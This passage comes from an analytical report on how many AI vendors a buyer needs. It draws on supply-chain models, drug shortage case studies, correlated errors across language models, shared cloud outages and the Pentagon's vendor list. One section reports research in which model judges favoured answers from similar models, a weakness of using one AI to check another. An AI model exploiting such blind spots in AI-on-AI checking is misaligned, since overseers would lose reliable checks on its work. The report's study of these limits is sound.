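Either of two changes to Elliott and colleagues' model removes the precipice. If each firm needs only one specially made input, or can buy from whichever suppliers are working at the time, reliability still falls as relationships weaken, but without a sudden drop. A company that can send its questions to any of several AI models is fairly close to the second case, unlike a developer that needs a particular chip. Ericsson also lacked that flexibility in March 2000, when a fire at a Philips chip plant cut off parts for its mobile phones. According to the 2020 draft, Ericsson lost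 hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business.

If the supply of a component is close to collapse, so is the supply of every product that needs it, directly or indirectly.

### What the models leave out

All these calculations depend on probabilities that buyers rarely know. Snyder and Shen say the chance and length of a disruption can be very hard to estimate, and call for models that still work when the estimates are wrong. Heizer, Render and Munson's textbook *Operations Management* asks students how they would even begin to find the probability of a super-event.

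The best number of suppliers is less sensitive to some errors than the total cost is. With *q* at 1% in the main example, two or three suppliers are best for any *p* between 2% and 20%. A second supplier is worth paying for if *p* is above about 0.9%. A buyer can therefore be fairly confident that it needs a second supplier without knowing exactly how often the first will fail.

Errors in estimating how often suppliers fail together are more serious. The 2003 draft by Babich and colleagues shows that when failures are rare, the chance of losing two suppliers together depends mostly on the correlation between their failures. If each supplier fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, both fail about 0.21% of the time, or about 21 times as often. A buyer relying only on outage records would need to observe its vendors for a very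 long time to tell these cases apart.

A buyer can get around this problem by estimating the damage from losing a supplier instead of the probability of losing it. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* identifies the sites in a company's supply chain whose loss would hurt it most, whatever the cause. An AI buyer could similarly switch off each vendor, cloud and routing tool in turn during a test and measure how much work stops. The buyer would then know where to spend on protection first, though not how much to spend.

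The term *p*ⁿ assumes that suppliers fail by chance, so it doesn't account for deliberate attacks. Someone who wants to stop a particular company can attack all its vendors on the same day, so this risk belongs in *q*, which extra suppliers don't reduce. An attacker might also disable a well-protected vendor to drive its customers to a careless one. The breach term has a related weakness, because thieves choose the easiest target and may move to another when a vendor improves its defences.

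Finally, the formula keeps *p* and *s* fixed as *n* changes, but suppliers may behave differently when they have rivals. A vendor that could lose a large customer might work harder to prevent outages, or it might spend less on security to lower its price. In the example, if competition for a government contract raised each vendor's breach chance from 2% to 3%, three vendors would cost 43.5 instead of 37.8. The government would then do better with two, provided that having only two did not weaken their security as well. An ordinary customer has little effect on how hard vendors compete, so it can treat *p* and *s* as fixed. A government that buys for hundreds of agencies or decides which developers may enter its market can't safely do the same.

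## What drug shortages show about keeping several suppliers

The formulas for choosing how many suppliers to use require failure rates that AI buyers rarely have. Medicine has better records, because governments track shortages and researchers can compare drugs made by one manufacturer with drugs made by several. Most of the evidence concerns generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired.

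### Four shocks

On 5 October 2004 Britain's medicines regulator suspended the licence of Chiron's flu vaccine factory in Liverpool, which was due to supply 48 million doses, about half of America's vaccine for that winter. Several lots contained Serratia bacteria, according to CIDRAP's *Salvage of Chiron flu vaccine unlikely*. American officials asked people at low risk of complications to postpone or skip vaccination, BioWorld reported. Another supplier, Aventis Pasteur, could add little because preparing flu vaccine takes more than six months. Canada had no shortage. It also relied on only two manufacturers, but neither was Chiron, according to the Government of Canada (2004).

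Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, caused severe allergic reactions in American patients between January and May 2008, and some of them died. Someone in China had added a substance that cost about a hundredth as much to make as heparin and that standard tests could not distinguish from it. Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) reports that Baxter, the major American manufacturer, and 14 other American companies recalled at least 11 drug products and 72 medical devices. The Chinese government disputed that the substance had caused the reactions, according to congressional testimony by Nelson (2008), but the drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) believed it had.

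In late 2022, FDA inspectors found shredded reports under stairwells and quality records doused in acid at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in India. Intas stopped production. It had supplied more than half of America's cisplatin, a cheap and widely used cancer drug, according to KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*. The FDA announced a shortage in February 2023. Demand moved to carboplatin, a related drug, which had also run short by April.

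The harm to patients was smaller than doctors had feared. *Generic platinum chemotherapy shortages did not increase deaths* (Raeke, 2024) describes a study of 11,797 people with advanced cancer. Use of the two drugs fell by 2.7% over the year and by 15.1% in the worst month, which suggests that about 1,000 patients nationwide did not receive them. The researchers found no increase in deaths, though they followed half the patients for less than eight months.

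The fourth shock was a flood in late September 2024, when Hurricane Helene closed Baxter's North Cove plant in North Carolina. The plant made 60% of the country's intravenous (IV) fluids, or about 1.5 million bags a day. Baxter limited hospitals to 60% of their usual orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Baxter International releases first IV solutions manufactured at hurricane-hit NC facility*, and some hospitals paused surgery. The plant had returned to its earlier output by mid-February 2025, but Baxter (2025) was still rationing some products that month. The FDA declared the saline shortage over on 8 August.

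| Shock | Cause | Share of US supply lost | Extra output needed from other makers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine, 2004 | Regulator found contamination | about 50% | about 100% | one winter |
| Heparin, 2008 | Adulterated ingredient | 15 companies recalled products | unknown | about 5 months |
| Cisplatin, 2023 | Regulator found quality failures | over 50% | over 100% | about 16 months |
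| IV fluids, 2024 | Flood | 60% | 150% | about 10 months |

If a supplier with a share *m* of the market stops producing, the others must raise their output by *m*/(1 − *m*) to replace it. Drug factories typically run at more than 80% of capacity, so they can raise output by at most a quarter. That would be just enough to replace a supplier with 20% of the market. Cisplatin had five approved manufacturers, but the other four could not replace the output of the fifth, Intas.

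### When closing a factory is also dangerous

In the flu vaccine and cisplatin cases, a regulator protecting patients from a bad product exposed them to a shortage. Whether closing a factory is safer than keeping it open depends on its market share as well as on how bad its product is.

Suppose 100,000 people need a drug and half of them get it from a faulty factory. If the fault seriously harms one in 1,000 of them, keeping the factory open harms 50 people. If the regulator closes it and the other makers raise their output by a quarter, 37,500 people go without. If one in 100 of those suffers serious harm, closure harms 375. But if the factory had only 10% of the market, the others could replace its output completely, and closure would harm nobody. A regulator can therefore be stricter with a small supplier than with a dominant one, which it might hesitate to close.

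In June 2023 the FDA let Intas resume exporting cisplatin if an independent reviewer certified each batch first, according to Citeline's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies*. The arrangement also covered carboplatin and 14 other types of injectable drug, and the FDA could end it once the shortage eased, CHEManager's *FDA Allows Oncology Drug Imports amid Shortage* reports. The agency also allowed temporary imports of cisplatin made by Qilu, a Chinese company, after assessing its quality. By September, supply was close to its earlier level. An AI regulator could similarly let hospitals keep using a flawed model under extra monitoring instead of cutting off every customer at once, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June 2026.

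Imports also helped after the flood. The FDA authorised shipments from Baxter's own plants in Canada, China, Ireland and Britain, and the first arrived about three weeks after the closure. Axios' *Imported IV fluid hits U.S. as shortages continue* (2024) reported that hospitals then had 50% more fluid than immediately after the hurricane. Factories in different places can therefore back each other up even if one company owns them all, as long as the problem isn't with the company itself.

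Earlier warning doesn't always help. Chiron sent its internal investigation to the British regulator on 24 September 2004, but the FDA received it only after the suspension, according to CIDRAP's *FDA mishandled Chiron vaccine problems, congressman says*. FDA officials said they would have reinspected the plant if they had seen the report sooner, but 11 more days would have made little difference because the vaccine takes over six months to make.

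### Why spare suppliers disappear

FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) analysed 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems preceded 62% of the shortages, and natural disasters only 5%. In most markets, scarcity raises prices, which attracts new supply, but only 18% of these drugs had a price increase of at least 50% that lasted six months. Sales fully recovered within a year, or by the end of a shorter shortage, for only 30% of the drugs.

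The FDA attributes drug shortages partly to buyers' limited information. A hospital can compare prices, but it usually doesn't know which factory made a drug or how well that factory controls quality. A company that pays for newer equipment or a backup production line therefore can't easily charge more for its product. Some contracts also let a purchasing group leave as soon as another maker offers a lower price, and the penalties for failing to deliver are generally weak.

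Suppose a company earns $500,000 a year from a drug and has a 10% yearly chance of losing a full year's production. A backup production line would save it $50,000 a year on average. If the line costs $200,000 a year, the company won't build it, even if a stoppage would cost hospitals several million dollars. The hospitals would gain from paying for the line together, but each would prefer the others to pay.

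Many companies stop making such drugs. An industry representative told KFF Health News that generics makers now lose money on about half of their products, up from a third. Forty percent of generic drug markets have a single manufacturer. FDA approval is not the main obstacle. For each drug in shortage, an average of three companies had approval to sell it but chose not to. An approval is a poor backup without a working production line, as is an AI contract without a tested connection.

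Low revenue doesn't explain every shortage. For 86 of the FDA's 163 drugs, revenue had been falling by 12.9% a year, compared with 3.3% for similar drugs that stayed available. The other 77 showed no such pattern, but their factories also tended to provide an unusually small share of their owners' revenue. Managers may have neglected those factories or used them to make more profitable products.

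More recent data also link shortages to low prices. Generic injectables in shortage cost $20 on average, compared with $169 for others, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*. The nonprofit US Pharmacopeia counted 75 shortages in 2025, down from 98 in 2024, while manufacturers discontinued 170 drugs, up from 106. Only four of the shortages were new, so the average time a drug had been in shortage rose by a full year, to 5.3 years.

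### Several brands, one ingredient

A hospital that bought heparin from two of the companies that recalled it would not have had two independent sources. This is false diversity, in which competing brands depend on the same ingredient. The FDA identified one Chinese plant, Changzhou SPL, as the source of the contaminated heparin. PBS News Hour's *FDA Links Heparin Deaths to Contaminated Chinese Supply* (2008) reported that the agency also found the contaminant in heparin from 12 Chinese factories, which had shipped it to 11 countries. A buyer that had traced its two brands to different factories might therefore still have received contaminated heparin from both.

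Shared ingredients can cancel most of the benefit of extra brands. Suppose five brands have separate factories, each with a 5% yearly chance of failing, but all buy an ingredient from one plant that also has a 5% chance of failing. Each brand then has a 9.75% chance of being unavailable, and the chance of losing all five is just over 5%, almost entirely because of the ingredient. The chance of losing two independent brands, each with the same 9.75% risk, is less than 1%, so five brands that share an ingredient give less protection than two that share nothing.

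It is hard to say how often this causes shortages. In *Analysis of Drug Shortages, 2018-2023*, McGeeney, McAden and Sertkaya (2025) found that manufacturers gave no reason for a third of shortages, and "other" was the most common answer. Manufacturers blamed a lack of the active ingredient in 11.1% of the cases where they gave a reason. USP studied the starting materials used to make active ingredients and found that 44% of the 75 drugs in shortage in 2025 needed at least one material produced in only one country. One country can have several factories, so this figure probably overstates dependence on single plants, but one export ban could cut off supply from all of them.

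Low prices also encourage false diversity. USP explains that manufacturers with thin margins may save money by concentrating production in large facilities. *Drug shortages*, a study in three countries, quotes the president of Austria's association of generics manufacturers as saying that "we frequently cannot afford to have more than one supplier".

Replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones doesn't necessarily reduce shortages. American factories made 47% of US injectable drugs by volume in 2025 but 57% of the volume in shortage. The North Cove plant was also American. Domestic production may protect a country from an export ban, but it can make a local flood more damaging.

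### Do more manufacturers prevent shortages?

AJMC (2026) reports that 48% of new American drug shortages in 2026 involved products with a single manufacturer. About 40% of generic drug markets had a single manufacturer, so the 48% figure is not strong evidence on its own for having more suppliers. A fair test has to compare drugs that ran short with similar drugs that didn't.

Santhireswaran, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Supply Chain Events and Risk of Drug Shortage in Canada*, studied 1,919 supply problems that manufacturers reported between 2017 and 2021. They matched each one with ten drugs that had no reported problem at the time, and counted a drug as in shortage if national purchases of it fell by at least a third within six months. Shortages followed 11% of the reported problems and affected 7% of the comparison drugs, so most reported problems did not lead to national shortages.

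In the study, drugs with five to nine manufacturers had 55% lower odds of a shortage than drugs with one, after adjusting for price, sales and other differences. If a drug with one manufacturer had a 10% chance of a shortage, a similar drug with five to nine would have a chance of about 4.8%. For severe shortages, in which purchases fell by at least two-thirds, the odds were 97% lower. That estimate is imprecise because severe shortages were rare, but the smallest reduction in its range is still 81%.

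Drugs with two to four manufacturers had significantly fewer severe shortages than drugs with one, but not significantly fewer shortages overall. This may be because losing one of only a few manufacturers still removes a large share of supply. If three equal manufacturers can't increase their output, losing one reduces supply by a third, which counts as a shortage, while a severe shortage requires losing two. With five equal manufacturers, losing one reduces supply by only 20%. Two or three suppliers may therefore be enough to prevent a total stoppage but too few to prevent a harmful shortage.

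Drugs with several manufacturers also had more incidents. They made up 62% of the reported problems but only 40% of the comparison drugs. This is probably because each additional company can have its own fault, just as each additional AI vendor can have a data breach.

American data support the Canadian result less directly. Callaway Kim, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Shortages Prior to and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, matched 731 reports of supply problems with drugs that had none. Reports were associated with about 8 times the odds of a shortage for brand-name drugs, which usually have one supplier, and 2.4 times the odds for generics. Brand-name drugs differ from generics in other ways, so the number of suppliers may not explain the whole gap.

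Two other studies are less encouraging. *Predictors of shortages of opioid analgesics in the US* found no significant benefit from having more companies make an opioid, although a company's own record did help predict shortages. *Drug supply and assurance* examined 980 drugs that Chinese authorities monitor for shortages and found that about 76% had at least ten manufacturers. That study had no comparison group, so it can't show that extra manufacturers are useless, but it does show that having ten doesn't guarantee a reliable supply.

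There is less evidence that additional suppliers make shortages end sooner. Santhireswaran and colleagues also measured intensity, which combines how far purchases fell with how long they stayed low. Once a shortage began, it was more intense for drugs sold as 25 or more separate products than for drugs sold as only one. They attribute this to events such as the recall of ranitidine, which affected every version of the drug.

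### What the remedies achieved

Purchase guarantees are meant to prevent shortages by keeping manufacturers in the market. Under China's volume-based procurement, companies offer low prices in return for a promised volume of sales. *Development and validation of the nomogram*, a study of hospital drug shortages, found that drugs in the programme had 57% lower odds of a shortage. The authorities may have chosen drugs that were already easy to supply, so the programme may explain only part of the difference. If the effect is real, it suggests that guaranteed sales can keep a supplier reliable even at a low price. A buyer that wants several suppliers would still need to divide the promised volume among them, because guaranteeing it all to one could drive the others out of the market.

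The FDA recommended a public rating of how well manufacturers manage quality, so that hospitals could reward reliable ones. A rating would be useful only if it predicted stoppages, and the agency acknowledged that suitable measures may be hard to find. It would also need buyers willing to pay more for drugs from higher-rated manufacturers.

Reserves can cover the weeks before imports arrive, but cheap, bulky products are expensive to store. Replacing one month of North Cove's output would have taken about 45 million bags of IV fluid. The health care company Vizient added IV fluid to its reserve programme in July 2025, according to Medical Device Network. That was too late for most of the shortage that followed the flood.

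Planning requirements have achieved little where officials did not enforce them. A 2020 law let the FDA require manufacturers to prepare for shortages. But the agency had not issued the guidance it needed to enforce the requirement, and no cisplatin maker had a response plan when Intas stopped production, according to MDedge's *Drugmakers are abandoning cheap generics*.

### How far the comparison goes

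Two brands of a generic drug contain the same active ingredient, so a patient can usually switch without any change in treatment. Even so, small differences can matter. The IV fluids imported from China had different labels and instructions, and hospital staff had to adjust. AI models are much less interchangeable, since two models may respond differently to the same request. AI customers may therefore need more suppliers than drug buyers do to get the same protection.

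Different AI models are more like cisplatin and carboplatin, two related drugs that can often replace each other, than like two brands of cisplatin. Results with such rough substitutes vary. Deaths among cancer patients did not measurably increase when doctors used alternatives to the platinum drugs. But McGeeney and colleagues cite a study of a norepinephrine shortage in 2011 and 2012, which found that hospitals used more of the alternative treatments for septic shock and the in-hospital death rate rose by 3.7 percentage points.

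AI buyers are better off in other respects. Expanding a drug factory can take years and cost more than $100 million, whereas an AI vendor with spare computing capacity can serve a new customer almost immediately. The length of drug shortages is therefore a poor guide to the length of AI outages, unless so many customers switch at once that the remaining vendors run out of capacity.

AI buyers can also judge some kinds of quality by trying a model on their own work, so a developer can charge more for a better model. They can't easily see how well a vendor protects their data or prepares for outages, so the vendor has less reason to spend money on either. Losing a supplier can also do less damage in AI. When a drug company leaves the market, its production usually stops, but other companies can keep running a published open-weight model after its developer has gone.

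## Do different AI models fail independently?

AI models from competing developers may not fail independently, because the developers train on much of the same text, rent from the same clouds and buy the same chips. Two models can therefore give the same wrong answer or stop working at the same time, so using both may give little protection against these failures.

### Counting correlated suppliers

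Correlation (ρ) measures how strongly two suppliers' failures are linked. It is 0 if a failure at one doesn't make a failure at the other more likely, and 1 if they always fail together.

Suppose a bank asks *n* models to value a house and takes the average. Each model's error is zero on average and has the same variance σ² (its average squared size), and every pair of models has the same correlation. The variance of the averaged valuation is then:

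σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* independent models would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of models:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With eight models and a ρ of 0.6, the effective number is 8/5.2, or about 1.5. If each model is typically wrong by £20,000, the average of these eight would typically be wrong by about £16,100, compared with about £7,100 if the models were independent.

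| Correlation | 2 suppliers | 3 suppliers | 8 suppliers | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

*Effective number of suppliers when the buyer averages their answers.*

The formula is especially relevant to insurers, because they rely on losses averaging out across many clients. If an insurer has 1,000 clients whose AI losses have a correlation of only 0.05, it is about as well protected as an insurer with 20 independent clients. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that dependence on a few large models is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses from failures at model providers,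 so a company hit by a common-cause failure may have to bear the loss itself.

Averaging is the wrong way to think about outages, because a buyer needs only one working vendor. If each vendor is down a share *p* of the time, then:

chance that two vendors are both down = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 1% and ρ is 0.6, both vendors are down 0.604% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently. The second vendor removes about 40% of the downtime instead of 99%. Measured this way, the two are equivalent to about 1.1 independent vendors, less than the 1.25 in the table.

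With more than two vendors, how often they are all down at once depends on why their failures are correlated. If all the correlation comes from one shared event, such as a cloud failure, eight vendors are all down 0.602% of the time, and the last six add almost no protection. The chance of that shared event is *q* in the formula for choosing how many suppliers to use.

### How often models make the same mistake

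*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two leaderboards that publish models' answers to standard test questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

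More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. The paper's regression for Helm predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average (better than roughly five in six models), would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong.

Buying from different companies helped less than a buyer might hope. Other things being equal, when two models both got a question wrong, coming from the same company made them only 2 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer on Helm, and 7 points more likely on Hugging Face. Sharing an underlying design added another 8 points on Hugging Face. Models sold under different brands can even be nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues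 knew of no public connection between the two.

These agreement rates describe only the questions that both models got wrong. They don't show how often both models were wrong, so they are not values of ρ. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and agree on 60% of their shared mistakes. With that agreement rate, ρ could still be 0 or 1. It is 0 if the models miss questions independently, in which case both are wrong on 1% of questions. It is 1 if they always miss the same questions, in which case both are wrong on 10%.

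A third test comes closer to measuring ρ. Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They scored 450 of the pairings by hand and treated the difference between a model's score and the human score as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. At that correlation, eight models have an effective number of 1.4, and adding more models cannot raise it above about 1.5.

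The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in the human score counts as an error for every model. If the researchers undervalued a good candidate, all the models that judged the candidate fairly would seem to have made the same mistake. A wrong answer key would have a similar effect on the leaderboards, especially for the best models, since they make few real mistakes.

### More capable models, more similar mistakes

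Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

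For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a confident answer counts for more than a near-guess.

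Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on two difficult tests and within each test's subjects. Question difficulty explained little of the increase. The pattern was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different design did not seem to prevent it.

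Better models can fail together less often even if their errors are more correlated, because each model fails less often. Suppose two older models are each wrong 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, while two newer ones are each wrong 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6. The older models are both wrong on 15.3% of questions and the newer ones on 3.1%. But when one of the newer models is wrong, the other is also wrong 62% of the time, compared with 51% for the older pair. The newer pair is safer overall, but each model is a less reliable check on the other.

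The agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both tested models available by early 2025, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Today's leading models are far more capable and are often used to write software and operate tools. Their mistakes may be more alike if the trend has continued, or less alike if developers' training methods have diverged.

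Similar mistakes matter most when a buyer uses one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

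Comparing two vendors' answers is still more likely to reveal tampering at one of them than a mistake that both models learned from the same data.

### When everyone uses the most accurate model

When many organisations rely on the same system, they can make worse decisions overall, even if the system never breaks and is more accurate than what it replaced. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2021 in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, where "monoculture" means a market in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm.

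A small example shows how this can happen. Two companies each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is far better than the others. A coin toss decides which company chooses first. Each company can use its own recruiter or a model that is available to both:

| | Ranks the best candidate first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Shared model | 60% | 20% | 20% |

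If both companies use the model, one of them hires the best candidate 80% of the time, whenever the model ranks that person first or second. If both use recruiters, the first company hires the best candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second company's recruiter independently chooses the best candidate over the other remaining one 65% of the time. One of the two companies therefore hires the best candidate 50% + (50% × 65%), or 82.5%, of the time. The model is better for either company alone, but when both use it, the same mistakes affect both choices.

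Neither company has a reason to go back to its recruiter on its own. When both use the model, each has a 40% chance of getting the best candidate. If only one went back, its chance would fall to 38%, although each would have a 41.25% chance if both went back. The loss from both using the model is small in this example, but it occurs in ordinary use, without any outage or attack.

Kim and colleagues tested the theory by simulating a job market with real résumés. Of the markets that used AI models, those where every employer used the same one were worst at hiring the best applicants, as the theory predicts. But employers did best with the newest model from each of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Making different mistakes is therefore not enough reason to choose a much weaker second model.

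When all employers used one model, the results for applicants were also mixed. Those who got jobs were happier with them, because a candidate the model liked received several offers and could choose among them, but more applicants got no interviews at all. In a simulation where each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews even when the employers used different models. That is about the share who would get none if only five or six employers each chose at random. With 20 employers choosing at random, it would be only 0.3%. Some of the gap between 20% and 0.3% may be fair, because some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

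### What vendors share

Vendors can have several things in common, and each leads to a different kind of failure:

| What two vendors share | What happens when it fails | Typical speed | What would make them more independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Both give the same wrong answer | Immediate, but easy to miss | A second model that makes different mistakes on the buyer's own tasks |
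| Cloud or network company | Both stop | Minutes | Different clouds and network companies |
| Chips | Neither can expand or replace worn-out equipment | Months | Chips from another designer and factory |
| One country's law | Both withdraw service | Overnight | A vendor elsewhere or a downloaded model |

Training data are the hardest to check because developers rarely publish a full list of what they used. Distillation can add a hidden connection, since a Chinese model that learned from the responses of Claude or GPT may have inherited some of their mistakes. That model would still keep working if a US order cut off access to Claude and GPT.

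A buyer can test for shared mistakes without knowing what causes them. It can give both models 1,000 of its own questions with known answers and see how often the second is wrong when the first is. If each model is wrong on 5% of the questions, independent models would share two or three mistakes, while models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would share about 31. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish such comparisons, since leaderboards already have the data.

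Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that run large models, and that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips. Chipmakers also depend on China, which produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. Even a large increase in the price of gallium would barely affect the cost of a chip, but a manufacturer that can't get any has to stop production.

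Market shares are much more concentrated by country than by developer. Akimitsu's concentration index for frontier models was about 490 by developer in 2025. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, equivalent to a drop from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, so it may change. A buyer could sign contracts with a dozen developers and still depend on decisions by two governments.

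### Outages at several AI services

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which delivers content for about 20% of the world's websites, took ChatGPT offline. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that users also had problems with Claude, Shopify and New Jersey's public transport website. The disruption lasted about five and a half hours. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced it to a change in a database's permissions and ruled out an attack.

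Cloudflare handles traffic between users and the services they visit, so two AI vendors that run on different clouds can still both depend on it. A buyer that asks its vendors only where their models run would miss this shared dependency.

An earlier failure at Google Cloud, in June 2025, also affected both ChatGPT and Claude, even though Google competes with their developers. VentureBeat reported that some Cloudflare services had problems at the same time.

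The outages of 3 September 2026 are harder to interpret. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok failed at 13:30. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex failed for some users from about 14:43 to 15:17, and Claude's problems ended by 16:16, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All three developers' services were therefore failing for at least some customers for about 34 minutes. Grok's outage lasted longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

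Each company gave a different explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the fault reached other companies that rent its computers. None of the three developers has said that the outages were connected. They may have been a coincidence, or users who lost one service may have overloaded the next, although OpenAI's explanation doesn't suggest an overload.

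Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, described outages as common but simultaneous failures of all three services as unusual. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises data on 51 days of serious disruption to AI services in early 2026. Claude accounted for 39, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. A Claude customer with a tested connection to ChatGPT could probably have kept working on most of those 39 days. A second vendor is a good remedy for ordinary outages, although it would not have helped during the half-hour outage in September.

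### The Pentagon's eight companies

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements cover eight companies but fewer independent models. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the search for alternatives to Anthropic. He distinguished between open-source developers, proprietary model developers and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". Oracle, which joined hours after the first seven, also mainly provides infrastructure.

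| Company | Main contribution | Ties to others on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proprietary frontier models (GPT) | Has used Google's cloud |
| Google | Proprietary frontier models (Gemini) | Has provided cloud services to OpenAI |
| SpaceX | Proprietary frontier models (Grok) | Rents Nvidia chips to Reflection |
| Nvidia | Open-weight model (Nemotron) and chips | Invests in Reflection |
| Reflection | Open-weight model (Beam) | Depends on Nvidia and SpaceX |
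| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud infrastructure | Can host other companies' models |

The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, so SpaceX belongs among the developers. The division isn't exact, since Amazon also trains models, including one in Kim and colleagues' résumé test. But the three infrastructure companies add little model diversity if the department uses them to run GPT or Grok. They do help protect against a cloud failure if the same model is ready to run on more than one of them.

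Reflection had no model of its own when it signed. It introduced Beam five months later, on 5 October (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). In the company's own tests, Beam scored about as well as a Chinese open model from July that already had a successor. Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*), so the department can now keep a copy in reserve.

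Reflection is less independent as a company. Nvidia has invested in it, and in June Reflection signed a $6.3 billion deal to use Nvidia chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. A long failure at that data centre could delay new versions of both Grok and Beam, and a shortage of Nvidia's chips would affect Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX together. Such a shortage would affect Google less because it designs its own AI chips.

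Even fewer models were actually in use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He expected to finish by the end of the month, slightly later than the 180 days first allowed. He mentioned ChatGPT and Grok as replacements on Maven, the military's main AI system for intelligence and targeting. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the department's unclassified platform offered three models from the end of August.

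ChatGPT and Grok were also among the services that failed together on 3 September. The classified networks are separate from the public internet, so that outage probably didn't affect Maven. The two models could still make the same mistake when they interpret a report, whichever network they run on.

The department's number of independent suppliers therefore depends on what goes wrong. If one developer refuses a task or goes bankrupt, models from up to four others might take over, although the two open-weight models may not be capable enough for the hardest work. If the problem is a shared mistake, five models with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to only 1.4 independent models.

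All eight companies are American, so they effectively count as one vendor when the risk is an American legal order. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* praises the "resilient American technology stack". The risk is small for the Pentagon because it belongs to the government that would issue most such orders, though a court or Congress could also bind all eight.

Bringing back Claude would give the department a fourth developer of proprietary frontier models. That would help if one of the other three developers failed, but it would add little protection against mistakes the models share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.65, adding the fourth would raise the effective number of independent models only from 1.30 to 1.36.

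## Can regulators oversee several developers better than one?

Each additional developer is another company for regulators to inspect. A regulator overseeing only one developer could assign all its experts to that company, but it would have no other developer to compare it with. The regulator might also hesitate to suspend the only model people could use.

### What each developer adds to the work

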